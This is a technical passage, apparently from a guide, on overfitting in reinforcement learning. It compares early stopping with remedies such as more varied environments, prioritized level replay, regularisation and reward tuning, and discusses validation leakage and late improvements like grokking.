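The full 20 passes of training gave the best single-answer results on three of the four benchmarks, but on the same three, five passes beat 10 and 20 when the model had 256 attempts at each problem (Pass@256). On OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, the model before RL had the highest Pass@256, so a developer who cared only about that measure would have done better to skip this training. AIME has only 30 problems, and its differences in Pass@256 amount to a single problem.

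Estimating Pass@256 on 500 problems takes 128,000 answers per checkpoint, which is too many for routine validation. A smaller $k$ may be enough to show that training has improved accuracy with one attempt but reduced it with several. On MATH-500, a model trained with ordinary GRPO was 13 points ahead of the original model with one attempt, but already behind it with eight (86.6% against 88.2%).

The grading rule can also mislead. Mathematics checkers usually look for the final answer in a particular place, so a model's score can rise because it has learned where to put its answer. When the same researchers accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, the original model's scores rose on every benchmark. Grading the original model under both strict and lenient rules shows how much of a later gain could be due to formatting.

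### Stopping before a late improvement

An agent may still be learning when its validation curve is flat. The best-known example is grokking, or delayed generalisation, a term that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2022 for small networks learning artificial tasks such as arithmetic. The network reaches perfect accuracy on its training examples early, while its test accuracy stays poor. Much later, test accuracy rises sharply. An early-stopping rule would have ended the run before this rise and kept a network that had only memorised its training examples.

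#### Training on a single problem

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* describes a milder form of late improvement. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single algebra problem, with 1,024 attempts at it in every step. Training accuracy approached 100% before step 100, but average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by another 3.4 points between step 100 and step 1,540. When they trained on a geometry problem instead, average benchmark accuracy rose by 9.9 points between step 500 and step 2,000.

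The model eventually showed signs of memorisation that a validation set would not have caught. By step 1,860, its reasoning about the sail problem had turned into unintelligible text in several languages, mixed with the correct solution. But its answers to test problems remained readable, and it scored 74% on MATH-500.

The researchers distinguish this from grokking, which depends heavily on weight decay, a technique that keeps a network's weights small. Here, weight decay made almost no difference. Without a bonus for varied output, however, there was little improvement after step 150.

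Several findings suggest that the single problem taught the model little mathematics. The variety bonus alone, with no reward for correct answers, raised MATH-500 accuracy from 36.0% to 63.4%, and the researchers attribute a large part of the gains to better formatting. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the experiment with logic puzzles and found that training on one puzzle improved performance on others of the same type but hardly helped with other types. The original researchers also saw no late gain when they trained on 1,209 problems, as test scores did not improve significantly after step 1,000.

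#### A long wait for the first successes

In other runs, the training reward is flat too. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write programs for an invented puzzle language. At the start, the model could not solve any of the problems in 128 attempts each, so ordinary GRPO made no progress. The researchers therefore first rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every case.

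For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs succeeded. The success rate then climbed suddenly to nearly 100%. With an evaluation every 25 steps, early stopping with a patience below about 18 evaluations could have ended the run before the model had learned the task.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) explains such jumps with a simplified mathematical model in which tasks need chains of reasoning of different lengths. Until the policy can complete a long chain correctly, nearly all its rewards on long tasks come from lucky guesses, which give no useful direction for learning. Meanwhile, training on shorter tasks improves the individual steps. Success on long tasks stays near zero until the steps are reliable enough, then rises quickly.

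#### What this means for patience

Most plateaus have a more ordinary explanation. *What Broke & Why*, a book-length guide, argues that a run which climbs and then flattens has usually learned what it can from the training tasks, and that continuing mostly wastes money. It also suggests checking the groups of attempts that GRPO compares. If the attempts within each group all get the same reward early in training, the run has lost its learning signal. If their rewards still differ while the average is near a ceiling, the run has succeeded.

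| Training reward during the plateau | Likely situation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Zero in every attempt | Nothing to learn from | Change the tasks or the reward, since waiting will not help |
| Near zero, with occasional successes | The agent may be close to a jump | Allow a long patience |
| Steady at a moderate or high level, with attempts still differing | The tasks have little left to teach | Stop, or add new tasks |
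| Close to the maximum | Usually finished, though slow gains are possible | Compare the likely gain with its cost |

The last row covers the sail problem, where training for 15 times as long raised the score by 3.4 points. That is about 0.24 points per 100 steps, whereas a single MATH-500 score near 73% has a standard error of about two points. A stopping rule with a short patience could not have detected such a slow improvement. It is better to average the scores of several neighbouring checkpoints and compare averages taken several hundred steps apart. Slow gains also occur with larger training sets. *PRISM* (2026) reports that several models' scores on code and mathematics benchmarks were still rising after hundreds of RL steps.

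A smoother measure can give earlier warning of a jump. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that grokking often looks dramatic because of the choice of metric, while the loss curves are less remarkable. For programs, the share of test cases passed is smoother than the share of programs that pass them all. However, when Sun and colleagues used the share of test cases passed as the only reward, it levelled off after about 100 steps with almost no program fully correct.

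### A validation set that wears out

Picking the best of many checkpoints biases the validation score because the top score is partly due to luck. A developer who changes the reward, the prompt or the learning rate after seeing the scores adds more bias by adapting the whole project to the same few tasks.

Access to the test domain can distort a comparison between methods. In image experiments on Colored MNIST, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, a method that tries to ignore cues that vary between domains. When they chose settings using the training domains, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% and ordinary training scored 52.0%. When they used the test domain instead, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. The method's advantage of almost 12 points therefore depended on access to the domain it was supposed to generalise to.

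They chose settings on one set of pictures and computed the final score on another, so the increase came from knowing which domain to prepare for, not from luck on particular pictures. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) treats the difference between the two ways of choosing as a measure of possible leakage. It recommends testing in several domains, because settings that happen to suit one are less likely to suit them all.

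The single-problem study has a weakness of this kind. Its table comparing different training problems reports each model's best score on MATH-500 across checkpoints and, separately, its best on AIME 2024. The best MATH-500 checkpoints come from steps as far apart as 20 and 1,940. The table scores each checkpoint on the same problems used to choose it, so there are no separate problems for estimating how much of the score is luck.

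To check for wear, the developer can draw a fresh set of environments and test two checkpoints on it: the chosen one, $c$, and a reference, $r$, fixed before anyone saw the scores, such as the last checkpoint. If $V$ is the score on the old validation set and $F$ the score on the fresh one, the wear is

$$w = (V_c - F_c) - (V_r - F_r).$$

Suppose the chosen checkpoint scores 0.69 on the old set and 0.61 on the fresh one, while the reference scores 0.62 and 0.59. The reference has lost 0.03, probably because the fresh environments are harder, so the remaining 0.05 of the chosen checkpoint's drop estimates how much reusing the old set has inflated its score. With only 100 environments in each set, chance alone could produce a difference of that size. The check covers tuning as well as the choice of checkpoint only if the reference comes from before the tuning, or from settings that the developer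 never adjusted.

Developers overfit to a validation set more slowly if they limit how often they check scores on it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each method 20 queries to the test domain, one for each combination of settings. They scored only final checkpoints there, since early stopping would have required many more queries. They also mention a technique from privacy research that adds random noise to each score before the developer sees it, which hides small differences so the developer can't tune to them. If a generator can easily supply new environments, it is simpler to replace the validation set between rounds of tuning.

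### Near-copies of training environments

A validation set may not be independent of the training data from the start. In an extreme case, about half of Chen and colleagues' Sokoban puzzles repeated training boards. Removing exact copies is not enough, because altered copies can remain. A common version of the image dataset Rotated MNIST makes its domains by rotating the same 1,000 handwritten digits through different angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard this as leaking test data, and they gave each domain its own digits instead. The equivalent in a maze game would be validating on the training mazes with recoloured walls.

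A shared template can make test problems resemble training problems in a less obvious way. Sun and colleagues saw the sudden jump on a family of puzzles that ask for programs that recognise a given sequence of colours. The 742 training problems and 100 test problems use the same template with different sequences. Near-perfect test results show that the model learned to solve the family, which was the researchers' question, but they are little evidence of how it would do on puzzles of another design. The same problem arises when held-out bugs come from the training repositories, as in BuggyMLE.

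Checking for near-copies takes three steps:

1. Put every environment into a standard form before comparing. For a maze or a Sokoban board, generate all rotations and mirror images and keep whichever comes first in a fixed order. For code or text, strip out names, numbers and formatting.
2. Remove exact matches, then find the most similar training environment for each remaining validation environment, for example by counting shared runs of words, and read the closest pairs.
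3. Report the validation score separately for environments with and without a close relative in training.

The third step matters because the two groups can move in opposite directions. In this invented example, half of the validation environments are near-copies.

| | Near-copies | Others | Whole validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Later checkpoint | 90% | 44% | 67% |

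When some validation tasks are closely related to training tasks, the overall validation score can favour a later checkpoint that does worse in new environments. If the related and unrelated tasks differ in difficulty, the starting model's scores on each group give a baseline. If many of the validation tasks are related to training tasks, the developer can split the data by a larger unit, so that all the tasks from one repository, template or source go to the same side of the split.

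For language models, copies of validation problems may also be in the text used to train the model before RL, which the developer often can't search. Problems written after training avoid this. *PRISM* tested two models on AIME 2026, a competition published after all its training runs had ended, and both models' scores improved consistently during RL. Nobody could have used those problems for training or for choosing a checkpoint. But there are only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by more than three percentage points, and a new competition can still contain variations on old problems.

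## What prevents overfitting besides stopping early?

With early stopping, a developer can only choose among the checkpoints that a training run produces. If all of them do badly in new environments, the developer has to change the training. The most direct change is to train in more environments.

### How many levels an agent needs

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and must reach a coin at the right end. Touching an obstacle kills it, and the coin is the only reward. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on eight sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth agent on an unlimited supply, where it encountered about 2 million levels. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs, for a small network with three convolutional layers and for IMPALA, a 15-layer network.

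| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

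The small network overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeably with 16,000, at which point IMPALA's gap between training and test performance had practically closed. With only 100 levels, the two networks did equally badly on new levels, so IMPALA helped only when it had enough levels to learn from.

The number of training levels needed to close the gap between performance on training levels and new ones varies widely between games. In a maze game where the agent sees only the 9 by 9 cells around it, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of them but 87% of new ones, and the gap disappeared only at about 128,000 mazes. In Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels.

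Training on more levels can also raise the training reward. This rarely happens in supervised learning, where a larger training set is usually harder to fit. In a harder version of CoinRun with coins scattered over many platforms, average training reward was 14.0 with 100 levels, 10.4 with 1,600 and 16.0 with an unlimited supply. Test reward rose from 2.2 to 8.9 to 15.9. This is plausibly because an agent can memorise 100 levels but not 1,600, and needs still more to learn skills that work in all of them.

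Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise in training reward with more levels to an implicit curriculum. Generated levels vary in difficulty, so a large set includes many easy and intermediate ones. An agent that learns to jump a gap in an easy level can use the skill in a hard one, but a memorised route only works in the level where it was learned. Higher training reward after adding levels therefore suggests that the agent is learning reusable skills, whereas higher training reward from repeating the same levels may come from memorisation.

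### Larger and better-designed networks

Cobbe and colleagues also trained IMPALA networks of three widths on 500 levels of each Procgen game, where doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights. Wider networks learned faster and did better on new levels, while the three-layer network almost completely failed to train. Extra capacity therefore did not make overfitting worse. The maze study found the same pattern, with larger convolutional networks both memorising more and generalising better. In CoinRun, a deeper and wider IMPALA improved on the original, but networks larger than that added little further improvement.

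The design of a network can matter more than its size. Most of the weights in IMPALA connect the final image features at each position to a single layer. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) instead averaged each feature over the whole image, which cut the double-width network from 1.44 million weights to 0.41 million. Their largest version scored 17% higher than IMPALA on new Procgen levels, with 35% fewer weights. The two designs scored similarly on the easy training levels, so most of the benefit there was in generalisation.

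Averaging discards much of the information about where objects are, so the network responds more consistently when one appears in an unfamiliar place. The gains were largest in games where the agent moves around a fixed picture. In CoinRun and Ninja, where the picture stays centred on the agent, IMPALA had an advantage on easy levels, especially early in training.

A new design can also reduce the gap between training and new-level scores without making the agent play new levels well. When Keshari added a component that combines features at several scales, the gap in Heist shrank from 4.47 to 3.41. But both designs scored near the level of random play on new levels, and about a third of the reduction came from a lower training score.

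### Which levels to train on

Training usually draws every level equally often, although an agent learns little from a level it has mastered or one it cannot begin to solve. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2021), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, choose levels by how wrong the agent's predictions were on its last visit. After an episode of $T$ steps in level $i$, its score is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left|\hat V_t - V_t\right|,$$

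where $V_t$ is the return that the network predicted from step $t$ and $\hat V_t$ is an improved estimate that uses the rewards it then received. The error is small in a hopeless level, because the network correctly predicts failure, and small in a mastered one. It is largest where the agent sometimes succeeds.

The probability of replaying level $i$ is

$$P_i = (1-\rho)\,\frac{\text{rank}(S_i)^{-1/\beta}}{\sum_j \text{rank}(S_j)^{-1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}.$$

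The level with the largest error has rank 1, $c$ counts the episodes so far, and $C_i$ is the count when the agent last played level $i$. The second term favours levels the agent hasn't played for a long time, because their scores are out of date. For Procgen, Jiang and colleagues set both $\rho$ and $\beta$ to 0.1. The exponent is then −10, so the second-ranked level gets about a thousandth of the weight of the first. About 90% of replays go to whichever level has the largest error, until practice on that level lowers its score.

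They trained PPO agents on 200 easy levels per game and also tested UCB-DrAC, which *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced. UCB-DrAC alters the agent's images during training and chooses the type of alteration automatically. The table gives returns on new levels for five of the 16 games, and the average over all 16 relative to equal sampling.

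| Game | Equal sampling | Level replay | UCB-DrAC | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 3.7 | 10.9 | 8.7 | 14.3 |
| Dodgeball | 1.7 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 10.3 |
| Heist | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Maze | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| Starpilot | 26.8 | 27.9 | 31.7 | 29.6 |
| Average, all 16 games | 100% | 128% | 130% | 176% |

Combining the two methods improved scores by more than the sum of their separate gains. But the average gives most weight to games where the ordinary agent scored very little, so the combined gain drops from 76% to about 30% without Bigfish and Dodgeball. The combination clearly helped in Maze and Heist, where level replay alone made almost no difference.

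#### Why choosing levels reduces the gap

Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain level replay by how easily the agent can recognise its training levels. They use an upper bound on the generalisation gap from earlier work:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(L,\pi)}.$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels and $D$ is twice the largest possible absolute value of the expected return. The mutual information $I(L,\pi)$ measures how much information the policy contains about which level the agent is in. It is zero if the policy contains no such information, and at most $\ln |L|$ if all levels are sampled equally often.

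Suppose returns lie between 0 and 10, so $D$ is 20. With 200 fully recognisable levels, the gap can be at most 4.6. If the mutual information falls from its maximum of 5.3 to 0.5, this bound drops to 1.4. With 20,000 levels, the bound is 0.6 even if the agent recognises every level. The developer can therefore tighten the bound by adding levels or by making them harder to tell apart.

Value prediction encourages the network to recognise levels, as with the two Ninja levels with different backgrounds. A very small prediction error may therefore mean that the network has recognised the level. Level replay limits further training on such levels by visiting them less often.

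On Procgen, Garcin and colleagues found that agents whose internal features contained more information about the level tended to have larger generalisation gaps. Choosing levels to minimise this information directly produced the smallest gap of any method they compared, but it damaged training performance so much that the agents were worse overall.

#### Generated levels can teach the wrong task

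If the developer can control the level generator, a program can generate new training levels as the agent improves. Garcin and colleagues tested this in a grid world where green moss tends to lie near the goal and orange lava far from it. The agent sees only neighbouring cells, so the best strategy is to follow the moss. Programs that drew levels at random or edited existing ones often produced levels without this pattern, and agents trained on them learned behaviour that suited those levels but did badly in the intended ones.

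Those agents still had small generalisation gaps, because they also did badly on the original training levels. Garcin and colleagues had more success generating levels with a model fitted to the 512 original levels, because it mostly preserved the relation between moss, lava and goal. Agents trained with this method earned 1.25 times the return of the next best method on held-out levels, though each method had only three training runs.

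### More kinds of environment

An unlimited supply of levels is not enough to prevent overfitting if they all come from one narrow generator. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to reach a goal using a laser scanner. The maps came from four generators, one each for scattered obstacles, mazes, irregular networks of passages, and layouts built from tiles, such as warehouses and caverns. They trained one policy on each generator and a fifth on all four. Each policy trained for 100 million steps, with new maps every million steps. The table shows the percentage of test maps on which the robot reached its goal, using 1,000 maps per generator and averaging over three runs.

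| Trained on | Scattered obstacles | Mazes | Passages | Tiles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Mazes | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 |
| Passages | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Tiles | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

The policy trained on scattered obstacles was nearly perfect on new maps of that kind, but it crashed in 97% of mazes because it had learned to drive straight at the goal, which works in open space. Memorisation cannot explain this, since the maps kept changing. The policy would have scored almost perfectly on a validation set from the same map generator.

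The policy trained on all four generators scored within half a point of each specialist or beat it, with about a quarter as much practice on each kind of map. This is strong evidence for mixing generators when the developer knows which kinds of map the robot will face. Jestel and colleagues tested the mixed policy only on kinds it had trained on, so the result does not show how it would handle a fifth.

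Varied training was not enough for mazes either, where the mixed policy still failed almost a quarter of the time. In a second experiment, with a slightly different reward, a policy without route information reached the goal in 70.3% of mazes. Adding directions from a route planner to its observations gave it information that more maps could not supply, and raised its success rate to 98.8%.

### Regularisation

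When new environments are expensive, the developer can instead make the existing ones harder to memorise. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues tested several standard methods with IMPALA and 500 training levels, where the unregularised agent solved 80% of new levels:

- L2 regularisation, as in the Freeway experiments, worked best with a strength of $10^{-4}$.
- Dropout worked best with a probability of 0.1 but reduced the gap less than L2 did.
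- Data augmentation covered random rectangles of the image with random colours.
- Batch normalisation rescales the signals within the network using averages over each batch of training data.
- Added randomness either replaced some of the agent's moves with random ones, or gave PPO a larger bonus for keeping its action probabilities spread out.

All these methods improved performance on new levels. Combining L2, data augmentation and batch normalisation helped only slightly more than the best of the three alone, which suggests they address much the same problem. Added randomness, in either form, helped most but combined poorly with the other methods. Cobbe and colleagues could not explain why. Agents with added randomness also trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as those with L2, so their results are not strictly comparable.

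How well data augmentation works depends more on the game. *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization* (2020) found that on Procgen, coloured rectangles, random cropping and random filters did worse than its own method of blending observations, and in some games worse than plain PPO. One problem is that an alteration can remove something the agent needs, such as an approaching enemy. Another, specific to RL, is that PPO compares an action's current probability with its probability when the agent took it, and the comparison is no longer valid if the image has changed in between. UCB-DrAC avoids this by leaving PPO's main update unchanged and separately training the network to respond the same way to original and altered images.

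#### Why randomness helped in CoinRun but not in the mazes

Added randomness was the most effective method in CoinRun, yet sticky actions and random starts did not stop agents from memorising mazes. These results are compatible because Cobbe and colleagues measured whether agents performed better on new levels, while Zhang and colleagues mainly tested whether agents could still memorise arbitrary rewards. The agents could, although their scores in new mazes improved somewhat.

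Randomness can improve an agent's skill by putting it in more varied situations. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that the noise from some regularisation methods also serves as exploration. In a platform game, a random move can leave the agent at an unfamiliar height or speed, and it has to recover. It therefore practises jumping from many positions, which is useful in any level. Such practice does not stop an agent from memorising arbitrary rewards in a maze, because the agent can still recognise the maze from the picture.

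The type of randomness also differed. Sticky actions tend to keep the agent near its usual route, while a random action can take it somewhere else. Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit of randomness to vary between games and to be smaller in those that are already unpredictable. Irrelevant detail in observations is another form of noise whose effect depends on the task. It reduced the damage from narrow training in language-model agents.

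### Tuning the reward with validation scores

A developer may be able to get a score from an environment without being able to train in it. For example, a company might let an outside agent probe a private copy of its computer network and report only how well it did. Usaratniwart and colleagues use such scores to adjust the reward that the agent receives in training. The adjusted reward is

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \nu \cdot \phi(s,a),$$

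where $r$ is the original reward, $\phi(s,a)$ lists the measurements of the robot's state and action, and $\nu$ contains one adjustable weight for each. Their method searches for good weights in five steps:

1. Train PPO for 30 million steps in one standard environment with the original reward.
2. Draw 60 candidate sets of weights.
3. Continue training one copy of the agent with each candidate reward for 81,920 steps, still in the standard environment.
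4. Score every copy by the original reward in 25 validation environments with different physics.
5. Move the search towards the weights that scored best, pass on the best copy of the agent, and repeat from step 2 for up to 100 rounds.

They compared this with PPO trained only in the standard environment and with domain randomisation, which trained directly in all 26 environments. The table gives average returns in 100 separate test environments over five runs.

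| Task | PPO, one environment | PPO, all 26 environments | Tuned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

None of the differences is statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons, which required a p-value below 0.00625. But with five runs on each side, the rank test cannot give a p-value below 0.0079, so no difference could have been significant. The tuned reward reached that minimum against plain PPO on the pendulum and Hopper, which means every run with it beat every plain PPO run. The evidence for an improvement on those two tasks is therefore stronger than the lack of significance suggests.

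It is less clear that the reward caused the improvement. The method keeps the best of 60 copies in every round, so some of the gain may come from repeatedly selecting agents by validation score. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and propose repeating the search with the original reward unchanged. That experiment would show how much selection alone can achieve, which would give a rough idea of how well early stopping would have done.

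The 25 validation environments no longer count as unseen. The agent never learns from its episodes there, but the method uses their scores to choose which rewards and which copies of the network to keep, up to 100 times in a row, so the scores are in effect part of the training signal. For this reason, Usaratniwart and colleagues report results from separate test environments. Returns there rose along with the validation scores, so they saw no sign of overfitting to the 25. A developer who also wanted an unbiased choice of checkpoint would need another set.

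### Where the gap stands on Procgen

The gap on Procgen is now small in some games but still large in others. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, trained agents on 200 easy levels of ten games for 25 million steps. Their network divides the image into patches and learns which pairs of patches should influence each other. A penalty pushes the network to keep only about 5% of the possible paths from image to action, so that it ignores most of the image.

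The table gives training return followed by return on new levels, averaged over ten runs. The last column gives the sparse network's gap on Procgen's normalised scale.

| Game | Standard convolutional network | Sparse network | Sparse network's gap, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 44.7 / 42.6 | 48.6 / 46.4 | 0.04 |
| Chaser | 7.8 / 6.1 | 9.3 / 8.7 | 0.05 |
| Fruitbot | 31.2 / 27.7 | 32.5 / 30.7 | 0.05 |
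| Leaper | 4.1 / 3.7 | 9.8 / 9.1 | 0.09 |
| Bigfish | 9.7 / 2.4 | 26.5 / 21.6 | 0.13 |
| Dodgeball | 6.9 / 2.2 | 13.2 / 11.0 | 0.13 |
| CoinRun | 9.8 / 8.9 | 9.5 / 8.8 | 0.13 |
| Climber | 8.4 / 5.0 | 9.2 / 6.8 | 0.23 |
| Heist | 7.4 / 2.0 | 8.4 / 4.1 | 0.65 |
| Maze | 9.3 / 4.7 | 9.8 / 5.4 | 0.87 |

On the rescaled measure, the average return on new levels rose from 0.29 with the standard network to 0.57 with the sparse one, while the average gap shrank only from 0.30 to 0.24. Part of the improvement came from switching to a network that compares patches, but in Dodgeball, a version without the sparsity penalty scored 3.9 on new levels, so sparsity accounts for most of the rise to 11.0.

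In Maze, the sparse agent almost always finds the cheese in training mazes but scores 5.4 in new ones, barely above the 5 an agent can get without seeing the screen. Horsch and colleagues expected little benefit there, because finding a route requires seeing most of the picture. In Dodgeball, by contrast, an agent mainly needs to see its own surroundings.

Higher scores are possible with 200 levels. In 2021, level replay combined with UCB-DrAC had already reached 7.2 in Maze and 4.9 in Heist, better than the sparse network in both. The comparison is rough because the networks and training settings differed, but methods that work well on average are not always the best for the games with the largest gaps.

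### How the remedies compare with early stopping

A limited search found no study that directly compared early stopping with any of these remedies, so the comparison below relies on separate experiments.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it can fix | Use with other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Validation episodes, and environments kept out of training | A fall in test reward late in a run | Possible with any run that saves checkpoints |
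| More environments | Building them, unless a generator does it | Memorisation of individual environments | Larger networks gained more from extra CoinRun levels |
| More kinds of environment | Writing new generators | Habits that suit only one kind | Added route information helped further in mazes |
| Level replay | Keeping a score for every level | Practice wasted on levels that teach little | Large gain with data augmentation |
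| Regularisation | Tuning, and sometimes longer training | Reliance on details of the training levels | Small extra gains, and poor results with added randomness |
| Reward tuning | About ten times as much training as domain randomisation | Poor performance under changed physics | Effect not yet separated from selection |

Early stopping usually takes the fewest resources of any method, but it can only recover performance the agent once had. In CoinRun, increasing the number of training levels from 500 to 16,000 raised IMPALA's score on new levels from 80% to 98% with no increase in training steps. Early stopping could match that only if a checkpoint from the 500-level run had scored 98% on new levels.

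Early stopping also reduces the number of environments available for training, because the agent cannot train in the validation environments. In CoinRun, doubling the training set from 500 to 1,000 levels raised IMPALA's score by 4.6 points, which suggests that holding back 100 of 1,000 levels would lower it by roughly 0.7 points. With only 200 levels, holding back 100 would lower it by roughly 6 points. With so few levels, early stopping helps only if it avoids a fairly large late fall in test reward.

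The reward-tuning experiment used the same 25 environments in two ways. Training in them directly took 50 million steps. Using only their scores took up to about 520 million steps, including the initial training, and produced similar results overall. A developer who is free to train in extra environments should usually do so, while keeping enough of them aside for evaluation.

Developers can combine early stopping with any of the other remedies, but they have to find the stopping point again each time. In Freeway, for example, the stopping point from the unregularised run would have ended the regularised run while its test scores were still rising.
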